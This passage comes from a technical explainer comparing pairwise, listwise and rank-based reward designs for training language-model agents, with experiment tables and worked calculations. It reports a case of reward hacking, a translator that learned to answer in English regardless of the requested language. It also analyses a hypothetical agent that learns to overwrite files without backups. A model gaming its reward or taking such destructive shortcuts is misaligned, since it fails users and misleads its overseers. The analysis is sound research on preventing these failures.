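4. The winner of 1 against 8 meets the winner of 3 against 6, and the other two winners meet each other. This takes 2 comparisons and keeps the top two seeds apart until the final.
5. The final takes 1 comparison.
6. The winner ranks first and the losing finalist second. The losing semi-finalists take places three and four, and the first-round losers take places five to eight. Total scores decide the order among trajectories that went out in the same round.

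The total is 7 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 14 comparisons, half of the 28 in a round robin. Judging each pair in both orders takes 28 calls instead of 56. For 16 trajectories, the seeded tournament takes 30 comparisons and the round robin 120.

This saving can make the ranking less accurate. If the second-best trajectory does badly against the anchor and becomes seed 8, it may lose to the best one in the first round and finish no higher than fifth. Fifth place out of eight has a standardised advantage of −0.22, so training would discourage the second-best trajectory. Ties can also cause odd results, because the published algorithm advances the second-listed trajectory, which in the first round is the lower seed.

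A knockout with 14 comparisons could not determine the full order of eight trajectories, even with a perfect judge. There are 40,320 possible orders, so identifying one takes 15.3 bits, and 14 win-or-lose results provide at most 14. The lower places therefore depend on the judge's numerical scores, though the judge at least sees an opponent when it gives them. With a perfect judge, an efficient sorting algorithm would need at most 16 comparisons. A round robin uses 28, and the extra 12 are useful mainly because they help average out the mistakes that real judges make.

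Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded tournament estimates advantages almost as accurately as the round robin. They infer this from the trained agents' win rates, not from comparing the rankings themselves. With 250 requests, each win rate has a sampling error of about 3 points, so the results can't separate the top two designs and only weakly separate the best from the worst.

### Results on travel, research and writing

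For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on example trajectories. They then compared ArenaRL with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips updates per response instead of per token. For GRPO and GSPO, the same judge scored each final answer separately.

Much the same team later tested two more baselines in *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026). Pref-GRPO compares every pair of responses. Writing-Zero (Jia and colleagues, 2025) picks one response at random as a reference and gives each of the others an advantage of +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't.

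A response that beats a share w of the other responses in its group has an expected advantage of w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1, so on average it gets the same signal as from a round robin, apart from a constant factor. The signal is noisier, though. For example, if the reference happens to be the best response in the group, all the others get −1.

The table shows win rates on the travel requests and on 100 research tasks. The research win rates count only completed reports.

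| Method | What the judge reads | Travel | Research | Reports completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
| GRPO | One final answer | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| GSPO | One final answer | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% |
| Writing-Zero | Two final answers | 25.8% | 40.1% | 88% |
| Pref-GRPO | Two final answers | 32.2% | 47.3% | 96% |
| ArenaRL | Two trajectories | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |
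| ArenaRL without fine-tuning first | Two trajectories | 35.9% | 54.7% | 99% |

On three writing benchmarks, ArenaRL averaged 80.3 points, compared with 73.6 for GRPO, 73.0 for GSPO and 72.2 for fine-tuning alone.

ArenaRL beats GRPO by a very wide margin on travel and research, but comparing answers is only one possible cause. ArenaRL's judge also reads the reasoning and tool calls, which GRPO's judge doesn't see. Pref-GRPO and Writing-Zero are a fairer test because their judge reads only final answers. They still beat GRPO on travel, by 16 and 9 points respectively, so comparing answers seems to help by itself.

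The research results are harder to interpret. Many agents ran out of context before finishing a report, and GRPO made this more common. If a missing report counts as a loss, GRPO succeeded on about 4 of the 100 tasks, fine-tuning alone on 5 and ArenaRL on 64. But a judge can detect a missing report without comparing it to another, so this failure can't come from the difficulty of telling good trajectories apart. Zhang and colleagues suspect that scoring trajectories separately favours longer ones. If so, a length penalty might have greatly improved GRPO's performance.

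Another concern is that Qwen3-Max was both the training judge and one of the two evaluators. In an ArenaFlow experiment, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the training judge instead, and the travel win rate rose slightly, from 55.4% to 56.8%. So the agents are not just learning Qwen3-Max's preferences. In the ArenaRL experiments, the evaluators also agreed with human judgments in 73.9% of cases.

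### Whether the baselines had equal judging

They did not. For one batch of 8 travel requests with 16 trajectories each, Zhang and colleagues report the following costs.

| Method | Judge calls | Judge tokens | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 128 | 0.29 million | 57 min |
| ArenaRL | 240 | 1.52 million | 76 min |
| Pref-GRPO | 960 | 3.87 million | 122 min |

The 240 calls equal 8 groups times 30 comparisons, so the count seems to include only one presentation order. Judging in both orders, as the ArenaRL procedure requires, would take 480 calls.

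ArenaRL thus used about five times as many judge tokens as GRPO. With the same number of tokens, GRPO's judge could have scored each answer five times and averaged the results. Averaging would reduce the noise that the ArenaRL experiment measured, which was the variation between repeated scores of the same trajectory. Suppose quality within a group varies as much as the noise does, and both follow a normal distribution. Scoring two random answers once each then puts them in the right order 75% of the time, and averaging five scores for each does so 87% of the time. Neither set of experiments includes a GRPO run with repeated scoring, which would be the most informative baseline.

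Two results suggest that extra judging does not fully explain the higher win rates. Writing-Zero needs only one comparison per response, so it makes about as many judge calls as GRPO, although each call covers two answers. It still won 25.8% of travel comparisons, against GRPO's 16.4%. ArenaRL won 20.8% with only two trajectories per request, which requires at most four judge calls. However, its lead over GRPO is small enough to be chance, and the judge in that run read full trajectories.

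ArenaRL's win rate rose from 20.8% with groups of two trajectories to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16. A method whose judging compute grows slowly with group size can therefore gain indirectly by using larger groups.

### Using the judge's reasons

A verdict alone leaves out most of what a judge works out while comparing two trajectories. ArenaFlow keeps some of it by having the judge also record, after each match, the steps that decided the result, strategies that could be reused, and which earlier strategies the winner relied on.

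The named steps get extra weight in training. If a trajectory has advantage A, each of its steps gets

step's advantage = A + max(A, 0) × g

where g runs from 0, for a step the judge never credited, to 1 for the most credited step in that trajectory. Credit from later rounds counts more, because the opponents there are stronger. The most important step in a successful trajectory therefore gets twice the usual push, while trajectories with negative advantages stay as they were. The strategies go into a shared memory, and the agent receives the three most suitable ones in its prompt.

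ArenaFlow won 55.4% of travel comparisons and 69.1% of research comparisons, using 248 judge calls per batch compared with ArenaRL's 240. Its travel win rate fell to 48.6% without the step weights and to 41.2% without the memory, while ArenaRL's was 35.9%. Most of the gain over ArenaRL therefore seems to come from the memory's written advice in the prompt rather than from a better ranking.

The judge's explanations also seem fairly reliable. Zhang and colleagues had three annotators mark the decisive steps in 200 comparisons. Of the steps the judge identified, 82% were also marked by a majority of the annotators, and the judge identified 77% of the steps the annotators marked.

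### The whole group in one prompt

A listwise judge avoids the tournament. RULER uses an off-the-shelf model as the judge. It saves tokens by including the trajectories' shared text only once, and asks the model to give each trajectory a score between 0 and 1 with a short explanation. OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight trajectories and warns that very large groups can confuse the judge.

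The company reports that models trained with RULER slightly outperformed models trained with hand-crafted rewards on three of four tasks. This result is useful to developers who would otherwise have to write a reward function. But it doesn't show much about whether relative scoring helps, because testing that would require the same judge to score each trajectory separately.

Yang and colleagues made this comparison for translation by prompting the same large models to score translations either separately or together. They also built a 7-billion-parameter judge, the Group Relative Reward Model (GRRM), which reads two to four translations, compares them in writing, ranks them and gives each a score. They trained it first on Gemini 2.5 Pro's group judgements of about 18,800 Chinese-English examples, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct orderings.

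The next table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly. The ordinary sets have human ratings. The difficult set contains idioms, slang and technical terms. Each of its pairs consists of an expert's translation and the best of four machine translations, and Yang and colleagues assume that the expert's is better.

| Judge | Reads translations | Five ordinary sets, average | Difficult set |
|---|---|---|---|
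| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Separately | 57.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Together | 66.4% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Separately | 52.6% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Together | 64.9% | 81.8% |
| 7B judge that reasons in writing | Separately | 50.6% | 38.4% |
| GRRM | Together | 62.5% | 73.9% |
| 7B Bradley-Terry model | Separately | 62.8% | 58.8% |

One of the paper's examples shows why a second translation helps. A Chinese shop sign gives a price of 75% of the original, using an expression that contains the numbers seven and five. One translation says "75% off" and the other "25% off". When DeepSeek-R1 scored them separately, it gave both 10 out of 10. When it scored them together, the contradiction was obvious, and it gave the wrong one, "75% off", a 1.

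Part of the large gap comes from ties. This measure counts a tie as an error whenever one translation is better, which is how a judge choosing between two translations can score only 38.4%. For example, a judge that gives equal scores to 40% of pairs and orders 80% of the rest correctly gets 48% on this measure, but would get 68% if each tie counted as half right. The difference between a tie and a reversed pair matters for GRPO because a tie favors neither response, while a reversed pair favors the worse one. Averaging over the judge's score probabilities, as Wang, Zhang and Choi do, would also break many ties without a second response in the prompt.

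The most informative comparison is with the Bradley-Terry model, which scores each translation alone and without written reasoning but learned from pairs taken from the same group judgements as GRRM. The two are equally accurate on the ordinary sets, so learning from comparisons was enough there, and seeing the responses together at scoring time added nothing. GRRM leads by 15 points on the difficult set, but its written reasoning may contribute as much to that lead as seeing the second translation does. The comparison with the other reasoning judge is less fair, because that judge learned from Gemini's separate scores, which are less accurate than Gemini's group judgements.

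Yang and colleagues then used these judges to provide rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter translator, with four translations per sentence. The table shows scores from an independent judge model that was given a human reference translation.

| Reward | Chinese to English | Difficult set, Chinese to English | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 85.5 | 80.8 | 65.7 |
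| 7B judge that reasons, separate scores | 89.0 | 84.3 | 8.2 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 88.9 | 85.6 | 64.9 |
| BLEURT | 88.2 | 83.4 | 82.0 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.3 | 83.9 |

The collapse to 8.2 is a clear case of reward hacking. The translator had learned to answer in English whatever language the user asked for, and the separate scores kept rewarding it. A program that checks the output language could have prevented this. Training with BLEURT, an older metric that scores each translation separately against a human reference, did not collapse either, so scoring responses one at a time does not always lead to this failure.

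When the target language is English, the translator can't exploit the weakness, and GRRM's advantage over the two 7B judges that score each answer separately shrinks to about 1 point on ordinary text and 2 to 3 points on difficult text. This smaller advantage is probably a better estimate of how much joint judging helps in translation.

### The case for separate scores

Bai and colleagues considered pairwise rewards for training image generators and editors but decided against them, partly because they require many more judge calls. They train with up to 24 images per prompt. Scoring these separately takes 24 calls, while comparing every pair takes 276, or 552 if each pair is judged in both orders. Comparing each image with only a few others takes fewer calls, but then an image's reward depends on which others it is compared with.

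They also object that verdicts can change with the order of presentation. They tested three models on pairs of edited images, showing each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Accuracy, average of both orders | Verdict changed when the order changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 25.5% |

A judge that chose at random would contradict itself half the time, so Qwen3.5-9B was of no use for this task. The other two models are about 71% accurate on the pairs where they don't contradict themselves. Their average accuracy is lower because they judge each contradictory pair correctly in one order and wrongly in the other, so it counts as half correct. Judging in both orders and treating conflicts as ties therefore works reasonably well, but it leaves between a quarter and almost half of the pairs undecided. All three models are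 far weaker than the judges that ArenaRL and ArenaFlow use.

Bai and colleagues prefer to use comparisons earlier, when training the judge. Their judge first writes a checklist for the image it is about to assess, then checks each point and gives a score from 0 to 10. To sharpen it, they take pairs in which one image is known to be better and have the judge evaluate each image eight times, without seeing the other. They then reward each evaluation as follows:

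- for the better image, 1 if its score exceeds the worse image's average by more than a margin m, otherwise 0
- for the worse image, 1 if its score falls below the better image's average by more than m, otherwise 0

If m is zero and the worse image averages 6.8, an evaluation gets the same reward whether it gives the better image 7.0 or 9.5. Widening the gap further does not increase the reward. When the researchers tried a reward based on the Bradley-Terry formula, which always gives a larger reward for a wider gap, the scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale.

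The whole procedure, including fine-tuning on about 48,000 annotated examples, cut the share of tied image pairs from 41% to 12% on one benchmark and from 57% to 21% on the other. Accuracy, with a tie counted as half right, rose from 54.6% to 68.4% on the first and from 53.5% to 63.9% on the second. Bunched scores therefore come partly from training and are not an unavoidable result of judging responses separately.

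But a wide spread of scores does not by itself make the trained model better. Bai and colleagues trained an image editor twice, once with their own judge and once with EditScore, a pointwise judge eight times as large. After 300 steps, the spread of rewards within a group had shrunk by 15% with their judge and by 51% with EditScore. The two resulting editors still performed almost equally well, scoring 4.52 and 4.51 on one benchmark and within 0.03 points of each other on two more.

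Training with Bai and colleagues' judge improved almost every image model on almost every measure, so separate scores can work as rewards. But they did not train a generator with pairwise rewards for comparison. They argue against pairwise rewards on grounds of cost and consistency.

### Calls, information and order

The next table compares the designs for a group of 16 responses. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls and responses read in every pairwise design.

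| Design | Judge calls | Responses read | Rounds that must run in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| One reference (anchor or Writing-Zero) | 15 | 30 | 1 |
| Seeded single elimination | 30 | 60 | 5 |
| Swiss system | 32 | 64 | 4 |
| Round robin | 120 | 240 | 1 |
| Whole group in one prompt | 1 | 16 | 1 |

The number of rounds matters because a tournament can't start its semi-finals before the first matches are over. A round robin needs four times as many calls as the seeded tournament, but with enough hardware its calls can all run at once. Separate scoring also lets the judge start on the first response while the policy is still writing the others, as Bai and colleagues do, whereas a listwise judge has to wait for the whole group.

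A listwise judge can provide the most information per call. Its ranking of eight responses carries at most 15.3 bits, compared with at most one bit for a pairwise verdict, and its scores add information about the size of the gaps between responses. A judge that handles long prompts poorly will provide far less. GRRM was trained on groups of at most four responses, and Yang and colleagues expect it to be less accurate on much larger groups.

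Order effects are also harder to remove from a long list. Two responses have only two possible orders, so a pairwise judge can compare them in both. Four responses have 24 orders and eight have 40,320. Averaging over a few random orders would reduce the error. For a group of four, averaging over four orders would take four listwise calls, the same number as scoring each response once.

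## What a ranking leaves out

Niu et al. and Wang et al. both got slightly better results when they replaced scores with rankings. They tested writing, maths and images, where one bad response does limited harm. But it is easy to construct cases where training on rankings alone pushes a model in the wrong direction.

### A small gain with a rare disaster

An agent might overwrite files without making a backup. Nine times in ten this saves a little time, for a reward of +1. One time in ten it destroys someone's work, for a reward of −100. A cautious agent always scores 0. The risky agent wins 90% of its comparisons with the cautious one, but its average reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1.

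With rank-based advantages and a step size of 0.1, the idealised update raises the share of responses showing the risky habit from 10% to 90% in 28 steps, whereas training on expected reward would reduce it.

GRPO's standardised scores can fail in the same way. The table shows the average advantage of risky responses minus that of cautious ones, when the group is split evenly between the two.

| Group size | Centred scores | Standardised scores | Ranks |
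|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −9.1 | +1.6 | +3.2 |
| 8 | −9.1 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| 64 | −9.1 | −0.3 | +1.6 |

A group of eight with four risky responses contains no disaster 66% of the time, and then every risky response gets +1 and every cautious one gets −1. If one risky response ends in disaster, it gets −2.65, but the other three get +0.40, slightly more than the cautious ones. A disaster with a reward of −10,000 would also get −2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation limits the penalty. In groups of 64, nearly every group contains a disaster, and the average for risky responses is negative.

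Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derived what GRPO maximises with groups of two and with very large groups. With two responses, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so GRPO maximises the policy's probability of getting the higher reward. With very large groups, it maximises the expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the current policy's rewards.

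They also worked out where training settles when a prompt has only two possible answers. For groups of two, the final share of the answer that wins more often is

½ × (1 − b + √((1 − b)² + 4b × reference share))

where b is the weight of the drift penalty divided by the difference between the answer's chances of winning and losing. A widely used training library sets the penalty weight to 0.04 by default. For the risky habit, b is then 0.04 / 0.8 = 0.05, and a habit that starts at 10% settles at 96%.

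Ranking still puts the disastrous response last. If disastrous responses differ visibly from harmless ones, for example when the agent overwrites a folder labelled "only copy", training can suppress those responses and keep the rest. The habit spreads only if the policy can't distinguish the two situations, or hasn't yet learned to.

### Where reliable magnitudes could come from

People usually defend ranking by saying that a reward model's magnitudes are unreliable anyway. This is a fair point about Bradley-Terry models, which infer the size of a difference from how consistently people choose one response over the other. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements that nearly everyone would choose: correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Both win almost 100% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry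 model gives them about the same value. A reward model fitted to such choices would not have learned the −100, so keeping its magnitudes would not prevent the disaster.

However, overriding an order doesn't require accurate magnitudes. If a behaviour wins with probability w and gains g each time, and otherwise causes a loss L, its average is negative whenever

L > g × w / (1 − w)

For w = 0.9, the loss only has to exceed nine times the gain. If the file loss is really worth −10 rather than −100, the average is −0.1 and the conclusion is the same. A developer who knows that deleting data is at least ten times as bad as a short delay therefore knows enough to add a fixed penalty for it. Training should centre the reward containing this penalty without dividing by the standard deviation, because dividing would weaken the penalty in small groups, as in the table. For ordinary differences in style,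 where nobody can say whether one gap is twice another, using only the order seems reasonable.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm that learns only from which response is better can always find the best model. Suppose one model is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a prompt about style. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the medical prompt and the other cares more about the style prompt. They produce identical data, so any such algorithm must choose the same model for both, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

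This matters only if improving some responses makes others worse, which does seem to happen. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples while training a model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose. Rank-based advantages resolve such conflicts by giving every fully ranked prompt the same total weight.

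As a remedy, the researchers asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The judgement is still relative, because people compare two responses, but the amount also measures how much better one is than the other. Labellers reported that giving an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. The researchers collected these amounts for more than 25,000 response pairs and trained a model to match them, using a version of DPO called CDPO.

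In one test, labellers could state directly which of two very simple models they preferred, because the models differed on only three prompts. CDPO favoured a model the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83%. In ordinary training on the collected data, CDPO and DPO favoured the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting each pair by the amount people would pay put CDPO ahead, 56.7% to 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style. These results are about what one would hope for from magnitudes, which should help on the pairs that matter more without making the model right more often. The gains are modest, and the experiments used DPO, not GRPO.

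### The best of a bad group

A ranking also omits how good the group is overall, so the best of eight bad responses gets a higher advantage than the worst of eight good ones.

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often failures benefit from this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to rate two candidate solutions to a problem. The reward was 1 or 0.5 if it rated the correct solution higher, and −1 or −2 if it didn't. In one batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of all responses were failures with positive advantages. For example, if six responses earn −2 and two earn −1, the mean is −1.75, and the two milder failures get standardised scores of +1.73.

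Their method, CoRPO, stops the baseline from falling below a threshold for acceptable work:

baseline = max(threshold, group mean)

With a threshold of 0, the milder failures get −1 and the worse ones −2. Once the group mean is above 0, CoRPO is the same as GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so good responses are still scored relative to each other. The group mean was the baseline for about 30% of responses early in training and about 80% by the end.

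This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. While every group mean is below the threshold, CoRPO's baseline is constant, and a constant baseline doesn't change the expected update. Suppose 70% of a policy's responses earn −2, 25% earn −1 and 5% earn +1, for an average of −1.6. The responses that earn −1 are better than average, so on average they become more common whether the baseline is the group mean or the threshold. CoRPO pushes them down whenever they are sampled, but it pushes the more common −2 responses down twice as hard, and some of the probability those lose goes to the −1 responses.

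The threshold changes the individual update. GRPO raises the probability of particular failures that the policy sampled, while CoRPO lowers it and spreads the probability over all other responses. This may preserve more variety. The next table gives the average accuracy over 16 attempts.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Maths | 60.2% | 61.7% |
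| Maths | Maths | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Maths | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the kind of problem it trained on. It did 1.5 points better on maths after training on coding, and about the same on coding after training on maths. Garg and colleagues conclude that it generalises better, but one gain that small is weak evidence for this.

We often want to reinforce the least bad response. A policy that never succeeds can improve only by making its better failures more common, as when Clay and colleagues gave credit for reaching the steps of a solution. But the ranking may favor some failures for reasons unrelated to success, such as a more confident tone. Lowering the probability of a good response is harmless if the policy replaces it with a better one, but wasteful if the responses were equally good.

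With right-or-wrong rewards, a threshold also supplies a signal when a group's answers are all right or all wrong. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes an advantage of +1 for every right answer and −1 for every wrong one, regardless of the rest of the group. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, training then discourages all eight, although the signal doesn't show what to try instead. The evidence on fixed baselines is mixed. The proposed advantage equals 2 × (reward − 0.5), so it has a fixed baseline of 0.5, and when Niu and colleagues used that baseline, training became less stable and less accurate.

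### A win rate that never rises

With ordinary rewards, developers can watch the average during training to see whether the policy is improving. They can't do this with win rates within a group, because the average is always one half, even if the policy improves or gets worse.

Training can still work because GRPO credits each response with its own win rate, not the group's average. Gao and colleagues show that the average has a gradient of zero, because nothing can change it, but a response's own win rate still depends on how good the response is. Subtracting the group mean doesn't weaken this signal, because the mean is always one half and so acts as a constant baseline.

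Fixed reference responses restore a measure of progress. If developers save some responses from the starting policy and keep comparing new ones with them, the win rate starts at 50% and can rise. ArenaRL's anchor doesn't provide this measure, because the current policy writes a new anchor for every group.

These win rates can also serve as rewards, but they become uninformative once the policy is far better than the references. If the policy wins 98% of the time and the judge compares each response with one reference, all eight responses win in 85% of groups, and those groups leave nothing to learn from. Stronger references fix this, but the new win rates can't be compared directly with the old ones. Subtracting the group mean also removes the absolute level that the references added, so they help mainly with monitoring unless the algorithm uses a fixed baseline such as 0.5.

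The average reward can also rise while the responses get worse. In Baldo and colleagues' experiments, the reward model's scores kept rising after the quality of the responses had begun to fall. Any training run therefore needs a test that is not part of the reward. Whitfill and Slocum used Arena-Hard, which compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4. CDPO won 5.9% of these comparisons and DPO won 3.8%. The two policies' average win rates against their own samples could not have shown this difference.

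### Verdicts that go in circles

Tripathi and colleagues found that pairwise judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. A Bradley-Terry model fits them best by giving all three responses the same score, which means it predicts a 50% chance of either response winning each comparison.

Win rates computed directly from such verdicts keep changing as the policy changes. If 50% of the policy's responses are A, 30% are B and 20% are C, the expected win rates are:

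- A: ½ × 0.5 + 0.3 = 55%
- B: ½ × 0.3 + 0.2 = 35%
- C: ½ × 0.2 + 0.5 = 60%

C gains the most, because it beats the common response A. Once C is common, B does well against it, and once B is common, A does well again. In the idealised update with very small steps, the product of the three shares stays constant, so the policy circles without settling. With larger steps, it spirals outwards until one response becomes so rare that the policy stops sampling it. If C happens to disappear first, A beats B and takes over.

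Gao and colleagues prove that when comparisons contain a part like this, which only moves reward from one response to another, GRPO with more than two responses per group does not follow the gradient of any objective. If every win probability equals one half plus the difference between two scores, however, the policy maximises the average score.

Cycles cause trouble only when they occur among the top responses. If one response beats every other response more than half the time, its expected win rate is always above the average of one half, so its share keeps growing even if the responses below it form a cycle.

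When there is no overall winner, the best policy may be a mixture of responses. Suppose three people rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each person is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no response beats both of the others. A policy that gives each response a third of the time loses, on average, no more than half of its comparisons to any alternative.

Game theorists call such a policy a *Nash equilibrium*, and Nash learning from human feedback aims for it directly. Vojnovic and Yun show that with groups of two responses, the reward part of GRPO's objective is the same as in Nash learning, apart from constants. The penalties for drifting from the reference model differ. Nash learning's penalty gives the game a single equilibrium, and an existing algorithm converges to it. GRPO's penalty probably also dampens the circling, but Vojnovic and Yun describe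 only where training could settle, without showing that it gets there.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how far methods that learn from comparisons can fall short of the best achievable average utility for users. Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee. The standard approach of fitting a reward model and maximising its score does worse, and its shortfall has no limit if the compared pairs aren't independent draws from one distribution. But Nash learning's equilibrium still depends only on which responses win. With no drift penalty, the equilibrium in the file example is to overwrite files without a backup every time.

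### Comparing failures only with failures

When a program can check the result, developers can apply that check first and use preferences only for what it doesn't settle. Niu and colleagues do this with their ordering and advantage clipping. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does it with bounded rewards for agents that fix bugs in software projects. Its method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding (BSR), uses the policy itself as the judge.

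1. The agent makes eight attempts at a bug, and the project's tests mark each one as a pass (1) or a failure (0).
2. The policy compares summaries of two failed attempts and picks the one that made more useful progress, with a strength from 1 to 3. It also sees a known correct fix, which the agent never sees. Eight failures take 20 comparisons instead of the full 28.
3. A Bradley-Terry model, weighted by the strengths, turns the verdicts into scores, which the algorithm standardises among the failures.
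4. A *dead zone* sets every score within 0.5 of the mean to zero. A smooth curve limits the scores outside it.
5. The algorithm centres the remaining scores, scales them so that the largest is 1 in size, multiplies them by 0.15 and adds them to the test result.

If all eight attempts fail and their scores are evenly spaced, the final rewards are 0.15, 0.12, 0.03, 0, 0, −0.03, −0.12 and −0.15. A pass always receives 1, so no failure can outrank it. BSR can also rank passes, as long as the largest bonus for a pass and the largest bonus for a failure add up to less than 1.

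BSR restores the difference between success and failure, and some information about size, because the reward for being the best failure is much smaller than the reward for passing. The information about size depends on how training computes advantages. Wu and colleagues used the leave-one-out baseline and did not divide by the standard deviation, so the best failure in the example gets an advantage of 0.17, while a single pass among seven unranked failures would get 1. Dividing by the standard deviation would raise the 0.17 to about 1.5.

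The dead zone removes the middle of the ranking, where the order is least certain, but it can't detect when all the attempts in a group are nearly equal, because standardising has already spread out their scores. Even tiny differences can put several attempts outside the zone, and the later scaling then gives at least one of them the full bonus or penalty of 0.15. To ignore small differences, the dead zone would have to come before standardising, for example by treating win rates between 45% and 55% as ties. The procedure can also erase a large difference. If one of eight failures stands out and the other seven have equal scores, only the standout falls outside the zone, and centring it on its own reduces its bonus to zero.

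The researchers trained Qwen3 models with and without BSR and tested each final model three times on 500 real bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

| Model and training steps | Tests only | BSR | Solved in three tries, tests only | Solved in three tries, BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% | 45.0% | 46.6% |
| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% | 46.6% | 48.0% |
| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% | 48.8% | 50.6% |

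BSR also scored higher in every setting on two other benchmarks, raising average accuracy by about 1 to 2 points. The judging made training take 20% longer, but the extra time doesn't explain the result, because BSR did better after 270 steps than ordinary training did after 400. Random bonuses of the same size didn't help. With them, average accuracy was 30.9% and the share of bugs solved in three tries fell to 42.8%, so the judge's verdicts must have contained useful information.

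It is less clear whether that information came from comparing attempts. The judge was given the correct fix, and a judge that scored each attempt separately against the fix might have done as well. Wu and colleagues briefly tried two alternatives, scoring attempts separately and ranking the whole group at once, but saw no clear improvement from either and didn't tune them. The policy was also only a moderately good judge. Its agreement with a stronger model was about 0.6 to 0.7, where random choices would score about 0.5, and late in training it fell somewhat.

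Ranking the passing attempts as well as the failures added little, perhaps because the tests had already covered most of what the benchmark measures. With only the failures ranked, the 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after 270 steps was 33.2%, and the share solved in three tries was 46.6%. Ranking the passes too gave 33.1% and 44.6%, and ranking only the passes gave 32.0% and 44.0%.

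BSR deliberately gives the best of eight failures a positive advantage, which CoRPO forbids. Reinforcing the best failure makes sense when the ranking tracks progress towards success, and a threshold is safer when it may not. Garg and colleagues' rewards came from how strongly the model rated two solutions, so a milder failure may only have been a less confident mistake. Wu and colleagues' judge, by contrast, looked for signs that an attempt was getting closer to the real bug.
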